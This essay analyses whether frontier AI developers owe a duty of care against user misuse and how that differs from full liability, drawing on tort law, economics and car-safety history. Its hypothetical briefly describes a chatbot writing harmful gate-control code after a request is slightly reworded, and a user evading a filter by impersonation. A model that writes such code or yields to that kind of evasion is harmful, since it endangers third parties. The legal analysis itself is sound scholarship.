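# The duty of frontier AI developers to reduce widespread harm, and how it differs from liability for misuse

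## The duty of care and liability for misuse

Frontier developers are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models are now widely used, and some people misuse them, meaning that they use them to cause harm the developer did not intend. Those users are responsible under ordinary criminal and civil law, but the developer's responsibility is less settled. One view is that the developer has a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to others. A much more demanding view is that the developer should be fully liable for misuse and pay for all the harm users do with its models, whatever precautions it took.

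A hypothetical case helps distinguish the duty of care from liability for misuse. A man named Pruitt, who cannot program, wants to hurt somebody. In one evening, a chatbot writes him working code that takes control of the motorised gate at a public car park. He brings the gate down on a stranger, Lena Dobbs, and breaks her leg. Before release, the developer's testers had found that the model would write such code if the user slightly reworded the request. A filter that caught most of these requests was ready and cheap to run, but the developer released the model without it.

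### Four regimes

Pruitt owes Dobbs for the leg under all of the regimes below, but her position against the developer varies greatly between them.

A liability shield is a law that bars or limits claims against a developer, so a person harmed by misuse may get nothing. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act shields online platforms from liability for content they host. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, think a shield that broad would be a mistake for frontier developers. A shield can also carry conditions. California's SB 813, described in AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), would have protected developers who complied with third-party safety standards. Under such a law, a missing filter would matter only if the standard called for one.

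Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Dobbs must show that releasing the model without the filter was careless and that this carelessness caused her injury. According to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), negligence is the only kind of tort liability (liability for civil wrongs) that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States today.

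Under strict liability, a developer is liable for harm caused however much care it took, so Dobbs need not mention the filter. American courts impose strict liability on a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, and are slow to add to it. A strict rule covering every misuse would amount to full liability. Ramakrishnan applies such a rule to a model that teaches coding so well that a novice learns to break into a crypto wallet, and concludes that virtually all courts would refuse to make the developer pay merely for releasing it. Legislators have drafted narrower versions. Rhode Island's S0358, as it stood in June 2025, would have made developers pay for injuries to non-users where the model's actions would count as negligent or intentional if a human had taken them.

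A prior duty is an obligation a regulator can enforce before any harm occurs. Suppose a statute requires developers to fit safeguards against the dangerous capabilities their testers find. The developer would have broken that statute on the day of release, and the regulator could have fined it even if Pruitt had never opened the chatbot. The fine would go to the state, not to Dobbs, though the violation would help her if she also sued for negligence.

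The table shows what the developer owes in three versions of the case. In the middle version, the developer had fitted the filter, but Pruitt got around it after weeks of posing convincingly as the gate's installer. The table assumes that reasonable care and the statute required only that the developer fit the filter.

| Regime | No filter, Dobbs hurt | Filter fitted, Dobbs hurt | No filter, nobody hurt |
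|---|---|---|---|
| Shield without conditions | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Negligence | Damages to Dobbs | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strict liability for misuse | Damages to Dobbs | Damages to Dobbs | Nothing |
| Prior duty to fit safeguards | Penalty to the state | Nothing | Penalty to the state |

Legislatures can combine these four regimes, and they already pair regulation with liability in aviation and nuclear power. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) considers a further option, no-fault compensation schemes, which would pay someone like Dobbs quickly without deciding who was at fault for the injury.

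### What Dobbs must prove in negligence

A negligence claim has five elements, and Dobbs must prove all of them to win. Courts group them in slightly different ways. The Supreme Court of Canada's version, which UBC Wiki reproduces, is a duty of care, a breach of that duty, damage, and causation "in fact and in law".

Van der Merwe and colleagues write that under American law, a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk of injury or property damage. The company owes this duty even to people it has no contract with, so it does not matter that Dobbs never used the chatbot. But under an old rule, people generally have no duty to stop a third person from harming someone else. Dobbs will argue that the developer helped create the risk by releasing a model that writes break-in code on request. The developer will answer that Pruitt alone created the risk. A judge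 who accepts that answer can dismiss the case before a jury hears about the filter.

Legal experts disagree about when courts should hold a defendant liable for enabling someone else's wrong. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, a defendant whose own conduct helped create the risk ordinarily owes reasonable care. Goldberg and Zipursky (2009), in *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort*, object that courts have usually imposed such liability only on narrower grounds, such as a jailer's control over a prisoner.

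English law looks less favourable to Dobbs. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics led by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a non-binding statement on harms from AI. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the statement's conclusion that a developer is unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse. The taskforce made exceptions for AI that was "obviously dangerous" and for a developer that had the power to prevent the misuse and should have used it. Dobbs could argue that the unused filter falls under the second exception, but the taskforce added that the more general-purpose the AI, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be.

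**Breach.** The developer breached its duty if it took less care than a reasonable developer would have taken. Courts weigh the likelihood and severity of the harm against the burden of preventing it, a comparison that the next section works through. Fathom, an AI governance organisation, gives the example of driving at night, which is dangerous but not negligent in itself, whereas speeding at night down a winding residential road could well be. Expertise raises the standard. *Operational Agency* (2026) points out that the *Restatement* requires people with superior skill or knowledge to use it, and AI developers have plenty of both. The developer might still be in breach even if all its rivals had skipped the filter too. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a tugboat fell short of reasonable care because it had no working radio receiver.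 Tugs commonly went without one, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost.

To prove **cause in fact**, Dobbs must usually show that she would have escaped injury but for the breach. Lewis & Clark Law School's *The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence* frames the test as what would have happened had the defendant acted reasonably, so the comparison is with the same model released with the filter on. If Pruitt could have copied equally good code from a public forum in ten minutes, the filter would have changed nothing and the claim fails. The test therefore makes it important to assess uplift, the help a system gives a wrongdoer beyond what other available tools would give. Victims may also have trouble finding the evidence. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that someone whose bank login is stolen may never learn that AI played any part.

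**Legal cause** is also called proximate cause or scope of liability. The older names are misleading, according to Open Casebook, because the issue is whether the defendant should answer for a harm that its carelessness did in fact cause. Much depends on whether a reasonable person in the developer's position would have foreseen harm of this general kind. Justia's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense*, a page on California's jury instruction, includes a 2013 ruling that only the "general character of the event or harm" must be foreseeable. It would probably be enough that people could foreseeably use the model to break into connected equipment and hurt someone, even if nobody at the company had imagined an incident with a car-park gate.

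Pruitt's crime is an intervening act, a later act by someone else that contributes to the harm. It becomes a superseding cause if a court treats it as ending the developer's liability, which a crime does not automatically do. Open Casebook explains that under the Second Restatement, the American Law Institute's earlier summary, a criminal act does not end liability if it was a foreseeable consequence of the negligence, or if the likelihood of such acts was what made the conduct negligent. The Connecticut Supreme Court (2019) likewise ruled that a third party's reckless or intentional conduct does not relieve a negligent defendant of liability when the harm is of a type within the risk the defendant created.

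The limit still excludes some claims. Suppose the filter had been fitted, and the developer's only lapse was a billing system that leaked Pruitt's card number to thieves. The leak enraged Pruitt, and he attacked Dobbs. She would not have been hurt without the leak, but her claim would almost certainly fail, because the risk of attacks on passers-by is not part of why leaking card numbers is careless.

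**Damage.** A broken leg plainly counts as damage. If Pruitt had frightened Dobbs or cost her money without touching her or her property, Dobbs would have a harder case, because negligence law protects people from emotional and purely economic harm only in limited circumstances.

If Dobbs proves all five elements, the jury divides the damages among those responsible, which is called apportionment. If the losses are $200,000 and the developer bears 20 percent of the fault, the developer's share is $40,000 and Pruitt's is $160,000. The rules vary by state. In the 2019 case, a Connecticut statute ruled out apportionment because the third party had been criminally reckless. States also differ on whether one defendant must cover the share of another who is judgment-proof (unable to pay the damages), as Pruitt may well be.

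Dobbs might also plead a design defect, a flaw that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided. Her alternative design is the same chatbot with the filter. This claim falls under products liability, which mixes strict and fault-based rules. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) says that products liability generally does not hold makers liable for misuse they could not reasonably foresee. The claim is available to Dobbs only if the court accepts that a chatbot is a product, and Ramakrishnan finds that no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service.

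### Conduct and outcome

The duty of care concerns the developer's own conduct, and a developer meets it by taking reasonable precautions. Pruitt is liable for what he did whether or not the developer met that duty. Full liability depends on the outcome. Once Dobbs has shown that Pruitt used the model to break her leg, the developer owes the same however careful it was.

When someone uses a model to commit a crime, the developer can be at fault for its own carelessness, separately from the criminal. Goldberg and Zipursky give the example of Owen, who hands his car keys to Duncan, knowing him to be very drunk. Duncan then runs down a pedestrian. Owen was careless when he handed over the keys, and Duncan's guilt does not lessen Owen's fault. Goldberg and Zipursky treat this as uncontroversial, even though they reject much of what the *Restatement* builds on it. In many such cases, courts used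 to look for the "final" cause of an injury and did not hold earlier wrongdoers liable. Apportionment has made that choice less necessary, since a jury can now hold Duncan mostly responsible and Owen partly so. In the same way, the developer was careless when it released a model it knew would write break-in code and left a cheap filter switched off, and Pruitt's crime turned that carelessness into an injury.

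Conversely, a developer can take care and a stranger can still be injured, because reasonable precautions reduce a risk without removing it. A developer that tested its model, fitted the filter and watched for attempts to get round it may have done all that the duty requires, yet Pruitt may still get through with enough patience. Dobbs's injury is just as bad, but her negligence claim is then against Pruitt alone.

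In practice, a negligence rule will sometimes work like a mild form of strict liability. A jury judges the developer's precautions after the injury, perhaps many years after, and Fathom doubts that lay jurors can work out which tests and safeguards were reasonable in a field that has since changed. Ramakrishnan concedes that mistaken verdicts, legal costs and pressure to settle may lead a developer to pay even when its decision was justified. Under a negligence rule, though, a developer can lower its exposure by taking care and keeping evidence of it, and it can ask a judge to dismiss a weak claim. Under full liability, taking care helps the developer only to the extent that it prevents injuries.

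### Moral, statutory and tort duties

A developer's "duty" can mean three things. A moral duty is what the developer ought to do, whether or not the law requires it. A statutory duty is set by legislation and usually enforced by a regulator. A duty in tort is owed to people who can sue if the developer breaches it. Some bills, including the proposed US Kids Online Safety Act, use the tort term "duty of care" for a statutory duty, which can cause confusion.

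The three often overlap, but not always. In *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006), the Supreme Court of Canada declined to hold the hosts of a private party liable to a person whom a drunk adult guest injured on the road. Goldberg and Zipursky agree with that result but allow that a host who closely monitors guests' drinking may be doing the right thing morally. A reader could likewise think that the developer was wrong not to have the filter but committed no tort against Dobbs.

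Statutory and tort duties also differ, although each affects the other. American courts often treat the violation of a safety statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence, if the legislature meant the statute to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. But unless the legislature has provided otherwise, van der Merwe and colleagues explain, courts typically regard compliance as necessary but not sufficient for avoiding liability. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires frontier developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents, and its findings state that collective safety depends in part on developers "taking due care". A developer could publish its framework, report every incident on time, and still be held liable to Dobbs over the filter.

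## The argument for a duty on developers

In *What I Would Do If I Were Working On AI Governance* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth suggested suing AI companies over deepfakes, facts made up by chatbots, and reports that employees faked with them. He hoped the lawsuits would establish a general rule that anyone who offers AI to the public must make it "robust to misuse". One commenter replied that making cars robust to misuse was not the manufacturer's job, and that carmakers should pay when poor quality control causes a battery fire, but not when a drunk driver hits a tree. The commenter argued that charging carmakers for every harm involving a car would ignore people's agency in using what they buy, and that carmakers capture only part of the benefit of cars.

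Wentworth argues from product design in *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* (2023). He describes an aeroplane in which the levers for the flaps and the landing gear were identical and side by side, so pilots kept retracting the wheels as they landed. Adding a small rubber wheel to the landing-gear lever solved the problem. Wentworth applies the same reasoning to deliberate misuse. He argues that with enough users, some will certainly misuse a product whatever the legal penalties, so only a change of design will reduce the total amount of misuse.

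He then argues that liability is not a ban. A steam railway that must pay for the crops its sparks set alight will keep running as long as the trains are worth more than the damage, and its customers will bear some of the cost. According to the Coase theorem in economics, who is liable would make no difference to efficiency if everyone could bargain at no cost. For example, if the cheapest way to prevent fires were to plant clover, which burns less easily, a liable railway would pay the farmer to plant it. Because real bargains are expensive, Wentworth would put liability on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. He thinks this is usually the maker when a widely sold product is misused.

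Under this rule, carmakers would in effect insure every car they sold and would have reason to invent devices such as sensors that detect alcohol near the driver's seat. Wentworth's real example is workers' compensation, which makes employers pay for injuries at work on a fixed scale, regardless of fault. Companies kept hiring, safety devices appeared on heavy machinery, and accident rates fell.

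Another commenter on Wentworth's post objected that he was treating malice like carelessness. A better lever spares every pilot the effort of constant attention, and pilots do not try to defeat it. Malicious users adapt to each safeguard, and refraining from malice takes no effort. The commenter also noted that workers' compensation, as Wentworth describes it, excludes wilful misconduct.

In response, Wentworth amended his rule. The maker would still owe the victim in full, but it could recover the money from anyone who caused the harm on purpose. The maker's liability then matters most when someone uses a product to do far more damage than he can pay for. Wentworth's example is a gunman whose shooting spree soon creates more liability than he could ever pay. The gunmaker or seller would cover the rest, so it would have good reason to know its customers. Suppose Dobbs loses $200,000 and Pruitt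 owns $5,000. Under the amended rule, the developer ends up paying $195,000, even if it had installed the filter.

Economists had already derived a similar rule formally. *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2005) models a competitive market for a dangerous product. When users can pay for the harm they do, it is best to hold only them liable, because they then take care and will pay extra for a safer product. When users cannot pay, they have too little reason to want safety features that protect strangers, and makers have too little reason to supply them. Hay and Spier show that the maker should then pay the damages that users cannot. This result can fail if harmless users are more sensitive to price than dangerous ones, because liability raises the price and drives away the harmless users while the dangerous ones stay. A chatbot could well be such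 a product, since an extra few dollars a month may make a student give it up but is unlikely to deter Pruitt, who needs it for only one evening.

Wentworth's rule also holds makers liable for harm they could have done very little to prevent. One commenter asked whether it would have bankrupted Boeing after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and another replied that Boeing could probably have afforded the damages. Under a duty of care, however wealthy Boeing was, it would owe damages only if a court decided that a reasonable aircraft maker would have fitted, say, stronger cockpit doors.

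### Five premises

The argument for a duty of care borrows much of Wentworth's reasoning but reaches a more modest conclusion. It has five premises:

1. A developer creates a risk to others when it releases a model that can help people do serious harm.
2. The developer knows more about this risk than users, victims or officials do.
3. It can reduce the risk cheaply at one point, the model and the service around it.
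4. It profits from the wide use that makes some misuse nearly certain.
5. The people at risk never agreed to it.

Most people would accept that someone who exposes strangers to danger for profit should take precautions whose burden is small compared with the danger. If so, a frontier AI developer should take such precautions. It does not follow that the developer should also compensate people who are hurt despite those precautions.

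The premise about knowledge has a long history in product law. In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Company*, a 1944 case about an exploding bottle, Justice Roger Traynor wrote that a manufacturer can anticipate some hazards and guard against others "as the public cannot" (quoted in Schachtman Law's *Tort Law's Sleight of Hand*). The developer in Dobbs's case knew about the weakness from its own testers, but other dangers may surprise everyone. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, points out that if developers do not know how to prevent a harm at reasonable cost, strict liability only penalises them. Choi does not think the less demanding standard of reasonable care would require developers to adopt research that is not yet well established in practice.

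Prevention that takes little effort matters more as the number of users grows. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it had passed one billion active users, according to CTV News. Suppose that a developer has 1.2 billion users a week and that only one in ten million of them attempts serious harm. That is 120 people a week, or about 6,200 attempts a year. Users are free agents, so these 120 people are to blame and the law should punish them, but blaming them doesn't help anyone find them beforehand among 1.2 billion. Every request passes through the developer's servers, so a single filter can cover them all, and one that stops 95 percent of the attempts would reduce 120 a week to six. The next section describes how carmakers used to make a similar argument about bad drivers and what became of it.

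A large user base also increases the harm done by mistakes. A filter that wrongly blocks one user in a thousand blocks 1.2 million people a week, or 10,000 innocent users for every would-be wrongdoer. A precaution that costs the developer almost nothing to run may therefore still burden many users.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and AI entrepreneur, doubts that the builder of a general-purpose model is the right party to regulate. He points out that an electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. *Stop Losing on AI Liability*, published by From the New World, quotes his prediction that if motor makers were liable for every harmful use, they would shut down or make motors too small for most purposes. In *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024), which criticises a Californian bill, Ng wrote that no AI builder could ensure that nobody would ever use its model to do damage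 on the scale the bill described. He wants regulators to deal with applications, such as medical software, and not the underlying technology.

Ng is right that developers cannot guarantee that everyone will use their models well. This is a serious objection to full liability, but a weaker one to a duty to take reasonable precautions. The comparison with motors is also loose. A motor maker loses control of a motor once it is sold, whereas a developer that hosts its own model can refuse a request, suspend a user or change the model's behaviour months after release. The comparison works better for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, because the developer gives up most of that control on release.

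Ng's division between technology and applications makes sense when a second company builds something on top of a model. A firm that sells diagnostic software knows its patients and its market better than the model's developer does, and it should be responsible for how the software performs. But Pruitt typed his request into the developer's own chatbot, so no second company was involved.

The premise about profit is easy to support. In 2026 OpenAI reported more than 50 million subscribers and an advertising trial that had reached annualized revenue of over $100 million in less than six weeks. The commenter objected that companies capture only part of the benefit their products bring. Suppose a model creates $300 million of value a year and does $100 million of harm, and the developer keeps $60 million of that value as profit. Full liability would turn the profit into a $40 million loss. The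 developer might then close the service, even though it does the public far more good than harm. Wentworth expects companies to pass such costs on to customers, but most chatbot users pay nothing, and OpenAI's figures show about one subscriber for every eighteen weekly users.

A duty of care burdens the developer less. If reasonable care means spending $20 million on safeguards, the developer still makes $40 million and stays open. The objection still has some force if courts often mistake careful developers for careless ones. Schwartzstein and Shleifer model courts and regulators that both make errors, and find that replacing lawsuits with regulation may be efficient when an activity's benefits to society are large enough compared with the harm careless firms might do.

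The premise about consent applies to Dobbs but not to the developer's customers, who accept terms of service and can leave. Hay and Spier explain that buyers will pay more for a product that is less likely to hurt them, so a well-functioning market rewards makers for protecting their own customers. Dobbs bought nothing from the developer and had no such influence over it.

### Doing harm and enabling it

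Pruitt broke Dobbs's leg, while the developer only made it easier for him. Many philosophers think that doing harm, such as pushing someone into a river, is worse than allowing it, such as by failing to throw them a rope. Enabling harm seems to fall between the two. The developer did more than stand by, because its model supplied the code, but the injury resulted from Pruitt's free choice.

This difference is a reason to blame the developer less than Pruitt, but not to excuse it. If a locksmith cuts a key for a man who plainly does not live at the address, and the man burgles the house, the burglar is more to blame, but the locksmith should still have asked for proof. The developer's share of the blame depends largely on how much the chatbot's help added. A shop that sells a hammer adds little to what the buyer could do with a brick. The chatbot gave Pruitt code for one particular gate, which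 he could not have written himself. If he could have found the same code with a short search, the developer would have been much less to blame.

The developer might reply that the locksmith could see his customer, whereas nobody at the company had ever heard of Pruitt. The company knew only that some user would try something of the kind. That knowledge justifies precautions that apply to everyone and inconvenience honest people only slightly, just as a pharmacist locks up the opiates without knowing which customer would steal them. It would not justify turning users away in general, since nearly all of them are harmless.

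AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, make it harder to separate the developer's responsibility from the user's. If the chatbot had connected to the gate and lowered it on Pruitt's instruction, the developer's product would have performed the harmful step. The developer would then look less like a shop that sells hammers, although Pruitt would still have chosen to hurt somebody.

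### How much care is reasonable

The best-known test of reasonable care comes from Learned Hand, the American judge who also decided the 1932 tugboat case. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose from a pier, he compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Most precautions lower the probability without removing it, so the comparison that matters is with the fall in expected harm. Under the Hand formula, a defendant must take a precaution if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents:

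B < (P before − P after) × L

Suppose a model carries a 1 percent chance each year of helping someone cause a $10 billion disaster, such as a cyberattack that cuts off a region's electricity. The expected harm is $100 million a year. A team that monitors the service for misuse would cost $40 million a year and cut the chance to 0.4 percent. This would reduce the expected harm by $60 million a year, which is more than the team would cost, so the developer must hire the team.

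Checking every user's identity would cost a further $40 million a year and cut the chance from 0.4 to 0.3 percent. This would reduce expected harm by only $10 million, so the developer may omit the checks, even though they might have prevented a disaster. Each precaution must be assessed separately because monitoring and identity checks together would cost $80 million and save $70 million, so a court that considered only the combined figures would wrongly excuse the developer from both.

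In practice nobody knows these numbers precisely, and small changes in them can change the answer. If monitoring cut the chance only to 0.7 percent, it would save $30 million, less than its $40 million cost, and the developer could leave it out. The burden also includes costs to other people. If the team kept suspending honest users by mistake, and this cost them $25 million a year, the full burden would be $65 million and the formula would no longer favour monitoring.

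The formula also counts a dollar of harm the developer enables the same as a dollar of harm it causes directly. Someone who thinks enabled harm matters only half as much would count the $60 million saving as $30 million and reject the monitoring. At any weight above two-thirds, the monitoring is still worth its cost.

Wentworth distrusts standards of care. He argues that doctors order needless tests because the tests protect them in malpractice suits, while hospitals remain unreliable about handwashing, which does prevent harm. Developers could likewise spend money on whatever impresses a jury. Wentworth would instead make hospitals pay for any harm that occurs in their care. One commenter answered that a list of reasonable precautions will never be quite right, but that strict liability for one party removes the other parties' reasons to take care. For example, the owner of the car park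 might have prevented Dobbs's injury by changing the gate's factory password.

### Harm beyond the developer's means

Suppose instead that the developer has only $2 billion in assets and could not pay for the whole disaster. A $10 billion disaster would bankrupt it and leave the victims at least $8 billion short. Like Pruitt, the developer would be judgment-proof, and its losses could not exceed a fifth of the harm.

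Under strict liability, a developer without a monitoring team can expect to pay 1 percent of $2 billion, or $20 million a year. With the team, it can expect to pay 0.4 percent, or $8 million, so it would spend $40 million to save $12 million. Under negligence, monitoring frees it from liability altogether, but that saves it only $20 million. A developer that considered only its own finances would skip the monitoring under both rules, although monitoring would leave society as a whole $20 million a year better off.

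The table shows what the developer spends on monitoring each year plus the damages and penalties it can expect to pay.

| Rule | Developer's assets | Without monitoring | With monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $10bn or more | $100m | $80m |
| Negligence | $10bn or more | $100m | $40m |
| Strict liability | $2bn | $20m | $48m |
| Negligence | $2bn | $20m | $40m |
| Negligence and a $30m yearly penalty | $2bn | $50m | $40m |

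Monitoring becomes financially worthwhile for a developer once its assets reach $4 billion under negligence, or about $6.7 billion under strict liability. The threshold is lower under negligence because a careful developer owes no damages. These figures assume that victims always sue and win. If they succeed only half the time, the threshold under negligence rises to $8 billion, and under strict liability monitoring is not worthwhile for a developer of any size.

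The largest frontier developers have far more than $2 billion, but the damages for some harms could exceed what even they could pay. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that tort law cannot give a company a financial reason to prevent harm so large that the damages would exceed its capitalisation. They add that judges sometimes find ways to limit liability for very large harms even when the defendant could pay more.

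This is the main argument for a prior duty. In the last row of the table, a regulator fines the developer $30 million for each year it operates without monitoring. The developer owes the fine whether or not a disaster happens, and with $2 billion it can pay, so monitoring is cheaper. A regulator that caught only half of all violations would need a fine of $60 million to have the same effect.

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four factors that bear on the choice between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. For the largest harms from AI, two of these factors favour regulation: the developer has a limited ability to pay, and it might escape a lawsuit because victims may never learn that AI played a part.

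Developers understand their models better than officials do, which is a reason to prefer liability to regulation. A legislature can partly overcome this problem by requiring safeguards against whatever dangers the developer's own tests reveal. Shavell (2012) shows that negligence liability also costs less to administer, because courts examine a defendant's conduct only after harm has occurred. If the risk of harm is 1 percent a year, a court would examine the developer's monitoring about once a century, while an inspector might visit every year.

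Legislatures can combine liability with regulation, and Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that society generally does better with both than with either alone. In the example, a yearly penalty must exceed $40 million to make monitoring the less expensive choice for the developer if it faces no lawsuits, but only $20 million if it also faces negligence claims.

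The law professor Gabriel Weil would rather strengthen liability. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he discusses the same gap between the company's losses from a catastrophe and the world's. He thinks negligence is too narrow to close it, a view that belongs with the proposals for liability without fault. The gap hardly arises for an injury like Dobbs's, because a frontier developer can easily pay $200,000, so the prospect of her lawsuit already gives it a reason to switch on a cheap filter.

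## Car safety features and the responsible driver

In the 1960s General Motors argued in court that it had no duty to make its cars safer in a crash, because people buy cars to travel, not to collide. One federal appeals court agreed in 1966, but another disagreed in 1968, and most American courts followed the second. Their reasoning is relevant to AI because a crash, like misuse, is often the fault of someone other than the maker. A company that sells millions of cars can also be certain that some will crash.

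### From Evans to Larsen

Roy Evans was driving a 1961 Chevrolet station wagon across an intersection when another car hit its left side, which collapsed and killed him. The Chevrolet had an X-shaped frame without the steel side rails that some other cars had, and his family argued that leaving them out was negligent. In *Evans v. General Motors Corporation* (1966), the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of the claim before trial. The majority accepted that General Motors could foresee collisions but held that they were not part of a car's "intended purpose". It observed that the company also knew people sometimes drove into water, yet nobody suggested that it should fit cars with pontoons. The majority thought that any requirement to make cars safe in collisions should come from legislatures.

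Judge Kiley dissented. He thought General Motors owed its buyers reasonable protection against accidents that it could expect and that careful drivers could not avoid. More than 45,000 Americans were dying on the roads each year. Kiley also pointed out that the company had advertised the steel side rails of its 1959 Oldsmobile as "added protection against impacts on the body sides".

Two years later, the Eighth Circuit decided *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968). A head-on collision had driven the steering shaft of a Chevrolet Corvair back into the head of its driver, Erling Larsen. He claimed that the steering had made his injuries worse, not that it had caused the crash. General Motors answered that it had no duty to build a car that was accident-proof or "incapable of injurious misuse". The court sent the case back for trial, reasoning that crashes are foreseeable whether or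 not the driver is at fault, so a carmaker must take reasonable care that its design does not expose people to unreasonable risk in a crash. It limited this duty to what the state of the art allowed and acknowledged that nobody could build a crash-proof car.

Lawyers call the resulting rule crashworthiness. Most jurisdictions adopted it, and in *Huff v. White Motor Corp* (1977) the Seventh Circuit overruled its earlier decision in Evans's case.

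An AI developer that says it never intended anyone to misuse its model is making much the same argument General Motors made in *Larsen*, that it did not intend its cars to be used in collisions. After that decision, the argument does not by itself defeat a claim about a car. Larsen still had much to prove, including that a better steering assembly was practicable and would have reduced his injuries.

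### Paying for the added injury

Under the crashworthiness rule, a carmaker is liable only for the harm beyond what the victim would have suffered in the same crash in a properly designed car. In *Jahn v. Hyundai Motor Company*, decided by the Iowa Supreme Court in 2009, Grace Burke drove through a stop sign and hit Glen Jahn's Hyundai. Jahn's front airbag allegedly failed to inflate, and he broke several bones, including his skull, hip and right leg. He settled with Burke and then sued Hyundai for the injuries that a working airbag would have prevented.

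Suppose the injuries in a case like this come to $500,000, and experts show that they would have been $200,000 with a working airbag. The careless driver alone is responsible for that $200,000. But she also helped to cause the added $300,000, since the airbag would not have mattered if she had stopped. In most states the jury therefore compares her fault with the maker's. If it finds her 70 percent at fault for the added injury and the maker 30 percent, the maker's share is $90,000 and hers is $410,000 in total.

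A minority of courts refuse to compare the driver's fault with the maker's, or limit the comparison. They reason that the maker's duty exists to protect people from foreseeable bad driving, so bad driving should not reduce what the maker owes. Most courts allow the comparison because, as the Iowa Supreme Court describes their reasoning, makers would otherwise pass the cost of careless driving on to customers who drive carefully.

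Sometimes nobody can separate the injury caused by the defect from the injury the crash would have caused anyway. Under one line of cases, the victim then recovers nothing from the manufacturer. Under the *Restatement (Third)*, whose rule Iowa adopted, the manufacturer is instead liable for the whole injury once the victim proves that the defect made it worse. Courts may still compare the parties' fault. The table assumes that each party pays only its own share.

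| Can the jury separate the added injury? | Rule | Maker pays |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Compare the maker's fault with the driver's | $90,000 |
| Yes | Do not compare fault | $300,000 |
| No | Maker liable for the whole injury, fault compared | $150,000 |
| No | Victim must prove the amount of added injury | Nothing |

Even a drunk driver can recover some damages for his own injuries. In the California Court of Appeal's *Doupnik v. General Motors Corp* (1990), Gary Doupnik left a wedding reception after several hours of drinking bourbon, ran off a bend at about 45 miles per hour and overturned. The roof collapsed and left him quadriplegic. His experts testified that several welds in a roof pillar were defective and that the roof would have held if they had been sound. The jury put his damages at $6,668,212 and his own fault, for driving drunk, at 80 percent, which left General Motors responsible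 for about $1.33 million. This was a manufacturing defect rather than a design defect, but responsibility is divided in the same way for both.

The commenter was therefore only partly right about American law when he or she told John Wentworth that carmakers should not pay when a drunk driver hits a tree.

### The 1966 Act and the lives it saved

While the courts disagreed about *Evans*, Congress legislated, as the majority in that case had recommended. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 authorised the federal government to set minimum safety standards for new vehicles. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts for all occupants, penetration-resistant windshields, padded instrument panels and dual braking systems among the features that became compulsory in the mid to late 1960s. Another was an energy-absorbing steering column, which addressed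 the kind of injury Larsen had suffered.

Airbags took much longer to become mandatory. Regulators ordered carmakers in 1977 to fit either airbags or automatic belts. The Reagan administration withdrew the order in 1981, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that the administration had not given adequate reasons for withdrawing it. Congress required airbags in a 1991 law, which covered all new cars by the 1998 model year.

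The Act created a duty that regulators could enforce before a crash happened. Congress meant lawsuits to continue alongside it, and wrote into the Act that a maker who complied with a standard could still be liable under state law. Judge Kiley expected lawsuits to matter because the Act's penalties were so small that a company might rather pay them than improve its cars. The Supreme Court later limited this liability in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), which concerned a claim that a 1987 car should have had an airbag. The Court blocked the claim because the federal rule for that year had deliberately given makers a choice of restraints.

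In the federal study *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, Kahane (2015) estimated that this equipment saved 613,501 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012. The yearly figure rose from 115 in 1960, when a few people wore lap belts, to 27,621 in 2012. The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015) reports that the study found 31 types of technology that make deaths less likely. Seat belts account for over 330,000 of the lives saved, more than half the total, according to Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA*.

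Kahane estimates how many lives safety devices have saved by working backwards from actual deaths. The government has kept a census of fatal crashes since 1975, and its researchers have measured how much each device reduces the risk of dying. Suppose a device halves that risk and 1,000 people die in cars that have it. Without it, 2,000 would have died, so the device saved 1,000 lives. Kahane's model does this calculation for all the devices together, and an extension covers the years before 1975.

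Kahane's total includes equipment that makers installed before a standard required it and improvements that no standard ever required, such as devices that tighten a belt at the start of a crash, so regulation does not account for all of it. Some makers would surely have fitted some of the rest without a requirement. Over the same period, vehicle occupant deaths per billion miles fell by 81 percent, from about 43 to about 8, but Kahane credits vehicle technology with only part of that fall.

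### Do safer cars make worse drivers?

The calculation is also accurate only if the device does not change how people drive. If drivers who feel safer go faster, the device caused some of the deaths in the census. If overconfident drivers had a quarter more crashes in the example, 1,600 people rather than 2,000 would have died without the device, so it saved only 600 lives. Pedestrians, whom seat belts do not protect, could be worse off.

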